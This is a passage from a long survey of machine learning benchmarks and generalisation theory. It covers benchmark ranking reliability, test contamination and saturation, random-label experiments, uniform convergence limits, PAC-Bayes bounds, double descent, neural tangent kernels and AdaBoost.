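Hardt, who also worked on the Kaggle study, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for anyone to use. Hardt thinks benchmarks worked because people used them to rank models. Accuracy changes even between similar datasets, but the order of the models often stays the same.

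The best evidence comes from ImageNot, a dataset described in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt's group matched ImageNet's size and number of classes but otherwise made the dataset as different from it as possible. A program picked the images from the web by comparing the text around them with the class names, and nobody checked the labels. When the group trained well-known network designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier designs by about as much as it had on ImageNet.

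Wrong labels don't always change a ranking either. Suppose two classifiers get 90 and 80 per cent right on a task with two classes, and a random tenth of the test labels are wrong. Their measured scores will be 82 and 74 per cent, still in the right order. The group proved that, when annotators are unreliable, labelling many images once each is better for ranking models than labelling fewer images several times.

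Most of this evidence comes from image classification with large training sets. Rankings change when conditions differ enough, as when LeCun's network lost to hand-designed features on the small Caltech-101 dataset. Hardt admits that researchers got away with neglecting the theory of benchmarks "mostly by sheer luck".

### Seeds, tuning and the choice of tasks

Hoeffding's inequality applies to one trained model, but papers usually make claims about a method. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so the same method gives a different score with each random seed, the number that determines the random choices. Suppose the scores vary with a standard deviation of half a point. A team that trains ten times and reports its best run will, on average, report a score 0.8 points above the method's true average. An equally good method trained only once will usually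 look worse. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) cites earlier work which found that differences between seeds can be larger than the improvements that papers report.

Unequal tuning can bias a comparison in either direction. Efron had warned that researchers put more work into the new method than into the old one they compare it with. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, worry about the reverse, because an established method has years of accumulated settings and software that a new one lacks. They don't measure the effect, but it could be large, given that LeCun's group more than halved its own network's error on the cluttered toys in three years.

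Results also depend on which tasks people choose, and when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the benchmark adds up each model's places and ranks the lowest total first. A scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A wins. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6, B's stays at 5, and B wins, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks for language models can change the order at the top.

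When there is little test data, luck can decide even who wins on a single task. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used surveys of 4,242 families to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that when researchers repeatedly drew new test sets at random from the same test data, the winner at predicting school grades changed more than half the time.

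### From a score to an ability

The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka compare benchmarks to intelligence tests. Psychologists study a test's validity by setting out what has to be true for a score to support a particular conclusion, then looking for evidence on each point. They don't assume that a test measures intelligence just because people call it an intelligence test.

Concluding from ImageNet that computers have become better at classifying images takes three steps. A model's score has to hold for other images collected in the same way, then for other image collections, and finally for image classification in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the first step is well supported, despite some worry about reuse of the test images. On other image collections, models keep their rankings but not their scores. The third step is plausible within limits, but about a fifth of ImageNet's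 pictures have more than one reasonable label and only one counts as correct. The top-5 measure, which accepts any five guesses that include the correct label, can also give odd results. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", it accepts the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", while rejecting a list with two other kinds of schnauzer and the street sign behind the dog. They conclude that ImageNet is good evidence about which models are better but much weaker evidence about how accurate any of them is in general.

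Low scores also need careful interpretation, because they can reflect limits in the data rather than how predictable an outcome is. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a score of 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant doing no better than guessing the average. The best entries scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. The surveys recorded 12,942 facts about each family, too many to learn how to use from so few families, and missed others that mattered. Researchers who later interviewed some of the families found that one girl had done better at school than predicted because of strong support from people outside her immediate family.

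Claims that a language model can reason about the law or understand other people's beliefs go further beyond what a benchmark score measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka say such claims also need a theory of the ability, to explain which answers it should produce and what else could produce the same answers. They don't think researchers can simply give language models tests designed for people.

### Contamination and saturation

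Language models learn from large amounts of internet text, which may include the test questions or material very like them. This contamination breaks the condition that the model be independent of the test data. Suppose a model can answer 70 per cent of questions of a given kind, but has also memorised the answers to a tenth of the test. It will score 73 per cent and beat a better model that scores 72 per cent without having memorised any answers. A longer test reduces the effect of chance, but not that of contamination if the same share of questions has leaked. On MMLU, a widely quoted test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the margin of error for a fixed model is only 1.1 points, so contamination could easily affect a score more than chance does.

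A model may also have been trained on similar questions without seeing the actual ones. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam, and suggests training every model on the same practice material just before the test. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures what a model can do after the extra training, which may not be what users of the original model want to know.

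A benchmark can also saturate, which means that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to rank them. The best methods now get about 99.87 per cent of MNIST's 10,000 test digits right, missing only 13. If a rival misses 20, the difference may well be luck. Lotfi and colleagues write that the leading benchmarks had largely saturated by mid-2026, and cite a study from that year of sixty language-model benchmarks, which found saturation to be the norm. Researchers usually respond by making a harder benchmark. But people came to trust ImageNet's rankings over many years of use, and when a new benchmark saturates soon after release, they have little time to check whether its rankings hold elsewhere.

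One proposal is to keep adding examples that current models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. Another proposal is to let models grade one another, which would help when they outperform the people who used to check their answers. Hardt reports that models favour their own answers. He also reports that if the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

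### The dispute over leaderboards in 2026

Lotfi and colleagues object to the dominance of benchmarking, though they don't think benchmarking was a mistake. They argue that an idea can prove useful for something its inventors never had in mind, as graphics processors did for neural networks, and that researchers may drop such an idea too early if it doesn't raise a score. They suggest that conferences accept some papers for novelty and others for performance, and choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit.

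One of their examples is the neglect of neural networks around 2000, which they attribute to SVMs' better results on the benchmarks of the day. The test results only partly support this, because convolutional networks had beaten SVMs on both the digits and the toy photographs. Reviewers going by those scores alone would have had good reason to keep convolutional networks, and results on a benchmark brought neural networks back into favor in 2012.

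Lotfi and colleagues make a stronger argument about safety. People disagree about what it means for an AI system to be safe or aligned with human values, and they have to work it out together, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is asking. A benchmark might count how often a model refuses harmful requests, but Lotfi and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that such scores reflect how safe or aligned a model is, and that researchers could settle on them too early.

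Defenders of benchmarks can point to AlphaFold, the protein-structure program whose developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 after it far outperformed earlier methods in a long-running contest. The statistician David Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and open competition let researchers check and build on one another's work quickly. Lotfi and colleagues accept this, but reply that benchmarks could only help people choose among ideas that researchers had kept pursuing without them. They also concede that nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarks may have prevented, but compare their case to protecting species before anyone knows which will prove useful. That is a reason to support a wider range of research, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on it. Another objection is that safety needs more measurement. Lotfi and colleagues want better measures too, but don't want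 unvalidated ones to determine which research survives.

Diaz-Rodriguez criticises both leaderboards and intricate theorems. Researchers often can't tell from a higher score which of several changes caused it, and a theorem about an idealised network may predict nothing observable in a real one. Diaz-Rodriguez proposes that researchers start with an idea about how learning works, derive an observable pattern from it, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. For example, theorists proved that gradient descent on separable data gradually turns a linear classifier towards the SVM's widest-margin boundary, even though the loss doesn't explicitly reward a wide margin. If something similar happens in deep networks, their margins should keep growing after they stop making training errors, and later experiments found that they did.

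Some researchers trust benchmarks more than such experiments, because someone who designs a test for a favourite idea can tune it, even unconsciously, until it gives the expected answer. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that researchers can guard against this by stating the expected pattern explicitly and including cases where the pattern shouldn't appear if the idea is right. The paper's example, about whether language models stick more closely to a topic after longer prompts, is presented as hypothetical, so it illustrates the procedure but isn't evidence that the procedure works better than a leaderboard.

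## Controlled experiments that tested learning theory

A test score measures how well a classifier generalises but does not explain why. Learning theorists had attributed good generalisation to properties such as a low VC dimension or a wide margin, and from 2016 onwards researchers designed experiments to test whether these explanations applied to deep networks.

### Networks that fit random labels

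In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues, including Samy Bengio, Hardt and Recht, gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a label picked at random from the ten classes. One frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship, so there was no relation between images and labels to learn. The group then trained standard networks on these images with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

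| Network | Parameters | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only somewhat longer than with true ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95 per cent of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and began fitting them sooner than real photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another.

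This result shows that no bound that ignores the labels can explain the network's accuracy on new images. A VC bound depends only on the set of classifiers and the number of examples, and it has to hold for every source of data, including photographs with random labels. With random labels, the Inception network gets 100 per cent right in training and 10 per cent on new images, so a valid bound must allow a gap of about 90 points. With true labels, the set of classifiers and the number of examples are the same, so the bound still allows 90 points, although the real gap is 14. A better proof cannot fix this, because the bound would still have to hold for random labels. The same problem affects Rademacher complexity, a refinement of the VC dimension that measures how well a set of classifiers can match random labels, and uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example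 can change the result.

SGD also found the networks that memorised the random labels, which counts against the defence of the older theory that SGD reaches only a small, simple part of the set. Networks also generalised without weight decay and similar measures, which might otherwise be credited with keeping them simple. Turning off weight decay and random cropping lowered the Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89 to 86 per cent. On ImageNet, turning off all such measures lowered accuracy from 78 to 60 per cent, a large loss but still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

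A network doesn't have to be unusually large to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d inputs each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

The experiment did not rule out bounds that also depend on the labels or the trained weights, such as margin bounds. Theorists proved many of these over the next few years.

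### A case where uniform convergence fails

Most of the new bounds still relied on uniform convergence, the method behind the VC bound. It shows that, with high probability, every classifier in a set has a training error close to its true error. Theorists hoped to get useful bounds by shrinking the set to the classifiers that training actually produces. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed a problem where even this smaller set gives no useful bound.

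Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with a few informative inputs and a million noisy ones. The informative inputs point in opposite directions for positive and negative examples. The noisy inputs follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the label. A linear classifier starts with its weights at zero, and training adds each positive example to the weights and subtracts each negative one.

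At the scales used in the proof, a new example's informative inputs add 4 to y·f(x), the classifier's total multiplied by the correct label. Its noisy inputs add or subtract a random amount, typically about 1, so the classifier misclassifies only about one new example in 25,000. On a training example, the noisy inputs add about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise.

If every noisy input in the training set has its sign reversed and nothing else changes, the noisy inputs contribute −32, the product is about −28, and the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong. The reversed set is as likely as the original because the bell curve is symmetrical. A uniform convergence theorem may ignore a small share of unlucky datasets, but it has to ignore the same ones for every classifier. Since every dataset is the reversed version of some other, ignoring all the reversed sets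 would mean ignoring every dataset. The best such bound on the gap is therefore close to 100 per cent, even if the theorem covers only classifiers that are nearly perfect on new data.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all the moved points wrong, although it did well on new random points.

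They also tested existing generalization bounds by training a five-layer network on MNIST, updating its weights after every image. Ten times as much training data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7, but it made the bounds almost five times as large because the weights moved further from their starting values. The problem was less severe when each update used more images.

The linear example is artificial, and the theorem doesn't cover training with explicit weight decay. It also concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can lie above or below the true error. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, all existing methods prove bounds of this kind. They conjectured that real networks resemble the linear example, with a simple overall boundary and many tiny irregularities around the training points.

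In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) later considered any bound computed from only the training set and the trained classifier, regardless of how the bound is proved. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, any labelling is possible, and the training set covers 50 of them. A classifier that fits those 50 may also be right about all the others, for an overall error of 0, or about half of them, for an overall error of about 25 per cent. The training set and the classifier can be identical in both cases, so any single estimate is at least about 12.5 points off in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues proved a similar limit whenever the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples, and concluded that a bound for large networks can be reliably tight only if it makes assumptions about the data or the training method.

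### Using measures to predict which network does better

A bound that is far too large might still rank networks correctly, as Burges found when he used one to choose a kernel width. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 measures from theorems and earlier experiments ranked networks. They chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at about the same low training loss, so that differences in fit wouldn't reveal the correct ranking.

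They scored each measure by how well its ranking matched the ranking of the networks' generalisation gaps. A score of 1 means every pair of networks is in the right order, and −1 means every pair is in the wrong one. An estimate of the VC dimension scored −0.25, mainly because deeper networks generalised better in this experiment. A bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input scored −0.54, so reversing its ranking would have given fairly good predictions. The best group of measures was based on sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. One of these scored 0.48, which means it ordered about three in four pairs correctly.

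Such scores can mislead. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflected only a network's depth would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure then scored 0.11, and the best sharpness measure scored 0.52.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging because a theory that predicts well on average may be completely wrong about a particular change. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and judged each measure by its worst result. Every measure always predicted the wrong effect for at least one change in the settings. This standard is severe, since a measure that fails in one narrow situation could still be useful elsewhere. Most of the measures reliably predicted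 the effect of more training data, but all had trouble with changes in width and depth.

Dziugaite and colleagues used the SVM to show why a correct bound can be a poor explanation. For data that a flat boundary can separate, the length of the weight vector can be used to bound the error. But doubling every weight after training makes the bound larger without changing the predictions. The length reflects how the SVM and the data interacted during training but doesn't itself cause the errors.

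Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis found an extreme case of this in deep networks. In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025), they trained a 50-layer network on small pictures of clothes and computed its path norm, a measure that combines the weights along every route from input to output. Switching from SGD to Adam, a popular variant, or changing Adam's learning rate could change the path norm by several orders of magnitude while barely changing the test error. Another well-regarded measure was less sensitive to these settings, but gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothes and the much harder CIFAR-10 photographs.

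The latest results are more encouraging. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that earlier studies had lost information by combining sharpness and complexity into a single number. They kept the two separate and predicted that a network with lower values of both would generalise better. With suitable definitions of sharpness and complexity, the prediction held across many designs, training methods and datasets, although some cases remained unexplained. It doesn't apply when one network is sharper and the other is more complex.

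### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that a model's error on new data often falls twice as the number of parameters grows. The error first falls and then rises as the model starts to fit noise, as textbooks used to teach, but then falls again once the model has more than enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. The researchers called this curve double descent and found it in neural networks, linear models with random features, and combinations of decision trees.

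Linear regression is enough to produce it. The following example adapts one from Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. The task is to predict a number y, which averages 0 and has a variance of 1. Each feature is a separate measurement of y with its own random error, also of variance 1. There are 20 training examples, and least squares picks the weights. If more than one set of weights fits the training data exactly, the program picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent also finds if it starts from zero. With d features, where d is at most 18, the expected squared error on new data is

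19 / ((d + 1)(19 − d)).

The values for 40 and 100 features are approximate.

| Features | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.015 |

Up to 18 features, the error in the table follows the textbook curve and is lowest at nine. At 18, the predictions are no better than always guessing 0, and from 19 to 21 the expected error is infinite. With 20 features, only one set of weights fits all 20 examples, and those weights are often huge, some positive and some negative, because they have to reproduce the random errors in the measurements. With 100 features, many sets of weights fit, and the smallest one spreads the weight over all the features. This is close to averaging 100 measurements, which is a sensible way to estimate y.

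The second descent is so deep here because every extra feature contains new information about y. If the extra features contained none, adding them couldn't lower the error below what the informative features allow. A penalty on large weights can remove the peak, as Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues proved for some linear models in 2020.

Double descent also predates the deep learning era. Wilson traces it back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for trees and several other non-neural methods, the second descent appears only because people count parameters in a misleading way, and that the curve becomes an ordinary U when plotted against a better measure of complexity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that Curth and colleagues did not examine deep networks.

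Kernel methods can also fit their training data perfectly and still generalise. Zhang and colleagues solved a kernel problem exactly on all of MNIST, with no penalty on the weights, and got 1.2 per cent of the test digits wrong. In 2018 Belkin, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal found that kernel methods did well even when they fitted wrong labels exactly. If a random tenth of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, in new data as well as in training, no classifier can be expected to match more than 90 per cent of new labels. The expected gap between training error and error on new data is then at least 10 points for any classifier with no training errors, however many examples it has. A bound on this gap therefore can't shrink towards zero, even if the classifier does as well as possible on new data. This resembles the puzzle that Burges had described for SVMs, except that a wide margin can't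 explain it.

### Infinitely wide networks

In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler found a closer connection between networks and kernels. Near its starting weights θ₀, a network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, and the slopes at the start of training act as fixed features. Taking the dot product of the slopes for two inputs gives a kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. The approximation holds only while the weights stay close to where they started, and in a very wide network they do.

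A network made of many copies of f(x) = abx shows why. It has m hidden units, and its output is the sum of the products aⱼbⱼx, divided by √m. Every weight starts at +1 or −1, and half of the products aⱼbⱼ are +1 and half −1, so the output starts at 0. To raise the output to 1 at x = 1, gradient descent moves each weight by only about 0.5/√m, which is 0.05 with 100 units and 0.0005 with a million. These small changes add up to the required output, so no single hidden unit has to change noticeably.

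In the limit of infinite width, the features are fixed and the squared loss is effectively convex in the weights, as it is for a kernel method. The proofs about gradient descent in extremely wide networks rely on this, so they leave out feature learning, which most people thought was the main advantage of deep networks.

Experiments have tested whether ordinary networks behave this way. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. It classified 77 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, about six percentage points less than a comparable finite network. A larger study by Jaehoon Lee and colleagues in 2020 found that such kernels did better than finite fully connected networks but worse than finite convolutional ones. The kernels did particularly well with little data. Arora and others reported that the kernels beat random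 forests and finite networks on a collection of small UCI datasets.

In 2021, Philip Long, who had proved the theorem about noise and boosting with Servedio, looked for feature learning more directly. He computed the same kind of kernel from a finite network before and after training, and trained an SVM with each. For some combinations of network and dataset, the SVM was much more accurate with the kernel from the trained network. Both tests used the same type of SVM and the same method of comparing images, so the improvement came from what the network had learned.

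These results suggest that much of a convolutional network's success comes from its design, which an infinitely wide network with fixed features shares. Feature learning accounts for a smaller but valuable part on CIFAR-10. Its share is probably larger on bigger and more varied datasets, where fixed features can miss more, but none of these experiments measured that. The usual infinite-width limit is also one of several. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "lazy" training, in which features stay almost fixed, from "rich" training, in which they change. Scaling the learning rate differently with width can preserve feature learning in the limit.

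### Bounds that depend on the trained classifier

Defenders of learning theory reply that critics have tested the wrong theorems. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, don't penalise a method merely because it could fit noise. A simple relative of these bounds, which Wilson uses, starts with a prior P, which assigns a probability to each possible classifier before anyone sees the data. With n examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h satisfies

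error on new examples ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The set of classifiers may be infinite, but the bound is small only for those that the prior gave a fairly high probability. One natural prior favours classifiers with short descriptions, giving a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ to a classifier that takes b bits to store.

This distinguishes true labels from random ones. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so describing a classifier that reproduces them all takes at least roughly that many. With δ = 0.05, the square-root term is then 107 percentage points, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network trained on true labels could have a much shorter description, but to bring the term down to 10 points, the whole network would have to fit into about 180 bytes.

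Some bounds on error exceed 100 per cent, but more refined ones do better. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy trained a network, with random noise added to its weights, to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They proved that its error was at most about 16 per cent, while the measured error was about 3 per cent. For random labels, their bound was vacuous. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters, by training it in a form that compressed well.

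Nagarajan and Kolter objected that many such guarantees apply to a compressed or noisy network instead of the original. Wilson replies that the bounds also cover ordinary networks with fixed weights, provided the networks compress well enough. A held-out test still gives a far better guarantee, so the value of a PAC-Bayes bound depends on whether it helps explain generalisation. Zhang and Louis doubt that tightness is enough, and argue that even the tightest compression bound fails some of their tests. They had more success with a PAC-Bayes bound based on how likely random weights are to fit the training data. This bound correctly ranked digits, clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs by difficulty, but it leaves out feature learning.

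### Fitting noise without harm

Another defence explains how a model can fit wrong labels without much damage to its predictions. Peter Bartlett, Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler proved in 2020 that this can happen in linear regression, and called it benign overfitting. The data must vary mostly along a few strong directions, and there must be many more weak directions than training examples. The smallest weights that fit the data then capture the real pattern along the strong directions and spread the noise thinly across the weak ones. A new example hardly overlaps with that noise, so its prediction changes little.

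Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier works in much the same way. Its few informative weights make the correct predictions, and its million noisy weights store details of the training set that rarely matter for new examples. Uniform convergence cannot explain why it generalizes, but a direct calculation easily can. A similar calculation is difficult for deep networks because nobody can yet separate the informative and harmless parts of their weights so cleanly.

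Wilson uses these results to argue that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. Wilson recommends that a model be able to represent almost anything, but favour simple solutions among those that fit. The example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the power of x, so that it uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. On three regression problems, it did at least as well as an ordinary polynomial of degree 2 or 15, whatever the number of examples. A similar polynomial of degree 150 could also fit pure noise. Wilson adds that a Gaussian process, a kernel-based method, reproduces the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues found with partly random labels.

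Wilson also doubts that SGD is the main source of the preference for simplicity. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues experimented on small problems, drawing random weights until some fitted the training data, and found that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. If most of the weights that fit also generalise, the training method matters less. Wilson agrees that deep networks are unusual in other ways, above all in learning their own features.

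Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that this argument relies too much on the word "simple". The classical theorems show that a small or inflexible set of classifiers has a small generalisation gap, whether or not each member looks simple. In the newer accounts, an individual classifier is simple if, for example, it has small weights or a short description. But a description that is short in one language may be long in another, so calling a classifier simple involves a choice. In an earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, preprocessing the MNIST digits raised the size of their kernel solution from 220 to 390 while halving its test error.

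The PAC-Bayes theorem is valid for any prior chosen in advance, so Wilson is right that there is a proved connection with generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues are also right that the theorem doesn't explain why networks that fit real photographs should have a high probability under a useful prior. Lotfi and colleagues attribute that high probability to the large amount of structure in real data. Their explanation is plausible and fits the random-label experiment, but it is an assumption about the world or about how people collect data, which researchers can test by compressing trained networks rather than by proving a theorem.

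### The dispute in 2026

The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), Wilson said that the real crisis was a failure to acknowledge progress, while Lipton thought that theory hadn't caught up with even the deep learning of 2014. Nakkiran suggested that useful understanding doesn't have to consist of proofs, and gave the theory of evolution as an example. Lipton also pointed out that older methods may never have been as well understood as people thought. Kernel methods in vision needed hand-designed features, and no theory explained why those features worked. Deep learning made this gap more visible by making the features part of the algorithm.

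By 2026 no theory could reliably predict, from the design and the data, how well a large network would generalise. Researchers had strong evidence that counting parameters was the wrong way to predict this, and good explanations of how linear models and kernels can fit noise harmlessly. Simon and colleagues think a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and expect it to resemble physics more than classical learning theory. Theorists would calculate what usually happens during training and check the results against experiments, rather than prove limits for the worst possible data. They admit that most training methods still come from trial and error, and that theory is little used in everyday practice.

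## Case histories of methods in which theory led, lagged or was wrong

A few useful methods came directly out of theory. Boosting began as a question in theoretical computer science, and research on infinitely wide networks produced a rule for setting learning rates. By contrast, batch normalisation was published with an explanation, and Adam with a proof, that other researchers found to be wrong. Developers went on using both methods and have trained a large share of all deep networks with them.

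### Boosting

In 1988 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether any weak learner could be turned into a strong one. A weak learner is a program that finds a classifier slightly better than guessing, for instance one that is wrong 40 per cent of the time on a two-class task, and it must do so whatever source the examples come from. A strong learner can get the error as low as the user likes, given enough examples.

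Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that classifiers only slightly better than chance can always be combined into an accurate one. His method trains one classifier, then a second on a mixture of examples chosen so that the first gets exactly half of them right, then a third on examples where the first two disagree. The three take a majority vote. If each has an error of at most ε on the examples it was trained for, the vote has an error of at most 3ε² − 2ε³, so an error of 40 per cent falls to 35.2 per cent or less. Three of these majority votes can be combined in the same way. After five levels the error is at most 2.8 per cent, although this takes 243 weak classifiers.

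Yoav Freund soon found a more efficient method, but its user had to know in advance how much better than guessing the weak classifiers would be. In 1995 Freund and Schapire removed this requirement with AdaBoost, which starts by giving all the training examples equal weight. In each round it trains a weak classifier on the weighted examples and adds up the weights of those that the classifier gets wrong. If this weighted error is ε, the classifier's vote counts for

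α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).

The program then multiplies the weight of every misclassified example by e^α and the weight of every other example by e^(−α), and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are ten examples and the first classifier gets three wrong. Its vote, α, is 0.42, and afterwards the three mistakes weigh 1/6 each and the other seven examples 1/14 each. The mistakes now carry half the total weight, so the first classifier is no better than guessing on the new weights, and the next one has to classify some examples differently to do better.

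Freund and Schapire proved that the error of AdaBoost's final vote on the training examples is at most the product of 2√(ε(1 − ε)) over all the rounds, where ε is the weighted error of each round's weak classifier. If ε is always 40 per cent, each round multiplies this limit by about 0.98. After 452 rounds the limit is below one in 10,000, so a vote trained on 10,000 examples must classify all of them correctly. The theorem assumes that the weak classifiers continue to do better than chance, which a user can check because AdaBoost computes ε in every round. Few theorems about SVMs or neural networks have an assumption that is so easy to check.

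Paul Viola and Michael Jones used AdaBoost in 2001 to build a face detector fast enough for live video. Each weak classifier compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in a window of 24 by 24 pixels, such as one over the eyes and one over the lighter cheeks below. AdaBoost selected useful comparisons from about 180,000 possible ones. Viola and Jones arranged the boosted classifiers in a cascade of 38 stages. The first stage used only two comparisons and discarded many of the windows that contained no face, leaving fewer for the later stages. The whole cascade contained 6,061 comparisons, but the average window needed only about ten. The detector was roughly 15 times as fast as a well-known neural network detector of similar accuracy.

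AdaBoost came from theory, and Viola and Jones used it to choose the features for their face detector. They designed the rectangular features and the cascade themselves. They also lowered the voting thresholds so that the early stages would miss hardly any faces, a change that AdaBoost's theorem doesn't cover.

### The dispute over margins in boosting

Freund and Schapire's first bound on AdaBoost's error on new examples, a VC bound, grew with the number of rounds. They therefore expected the method to overfit if it ran for too long, but in experiments it often didn't. When Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee boosted decision trees to recognise printed letters, the training error reached zero after five rounds. The test error was then 8.4 per cent, and it fell to 3.1 per cent after 1,000 rounds.

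In 1998 the four proposed an explanation based on margins. In a weighted vote, an example's margin is the share of the vote for the right answer minus the largest share for any wrong one. With two classes, a vote of 70 to 30 for the right answer gives a margin of 0.4. They proved a bound on the test error that depends on how many training examples have small margins but not on the number of rounds. In the letter experiment, the smallest margin rose from 0.14 after five rounds to 0.55 after 1,000. Like the margin bounds for SVMs, the bound was far too loose to predict the test error.

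Breiman tested whether margins explain AdaBoost's success by designing arc-gv, a boosting method that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost but usually made more errors on test data, and Breiman concluded that margins weren't the explanation. Lev Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment in 2006 and found a flaw. Breiman had given both methods trees with the same number of leaves, but arc-gv had built deeper trees, which are arguably more complex, and the bound on test error depends on complexity as well as margins. When Reyzin and Schapire allowed only trees with a single split, arc-gv's smallest margin was still larger than AdaBoost's, but AdaBoost had larger margins on most examples and made fewer test errors.

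The margin explanation of AdaBoost survived in a weaker form, in which the whole distribution of margins matters rather than just the smallest one. This version is harder to refute, since one distribution can be better than another in some places and worse in others. In 2017 Abraham Wyner and colleagues argued, without relying on margins, that averaging many classifiers that fit the data exactly confines the effect of each wrong label to a small neighbourhood, much as in benign overfitting. AdaBoost can still do badly when many labels are wrong, as Long and Servedio had shown. The theory that led to AdaBoost has held up much better than the theories of why it generalises.

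### Learning rates for wide networks

The learning rate sets the size of the steps in SGD and its variants. If it is too low, training is slow, and if it is too high, the loss may grow without limit. Developers usually find a good value by trying several, but the largest networks take too much computing to train more than once or twice. A value tuned on a small network may not suit a larger one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten as the hidden layers grew from 256 units to 8,192.

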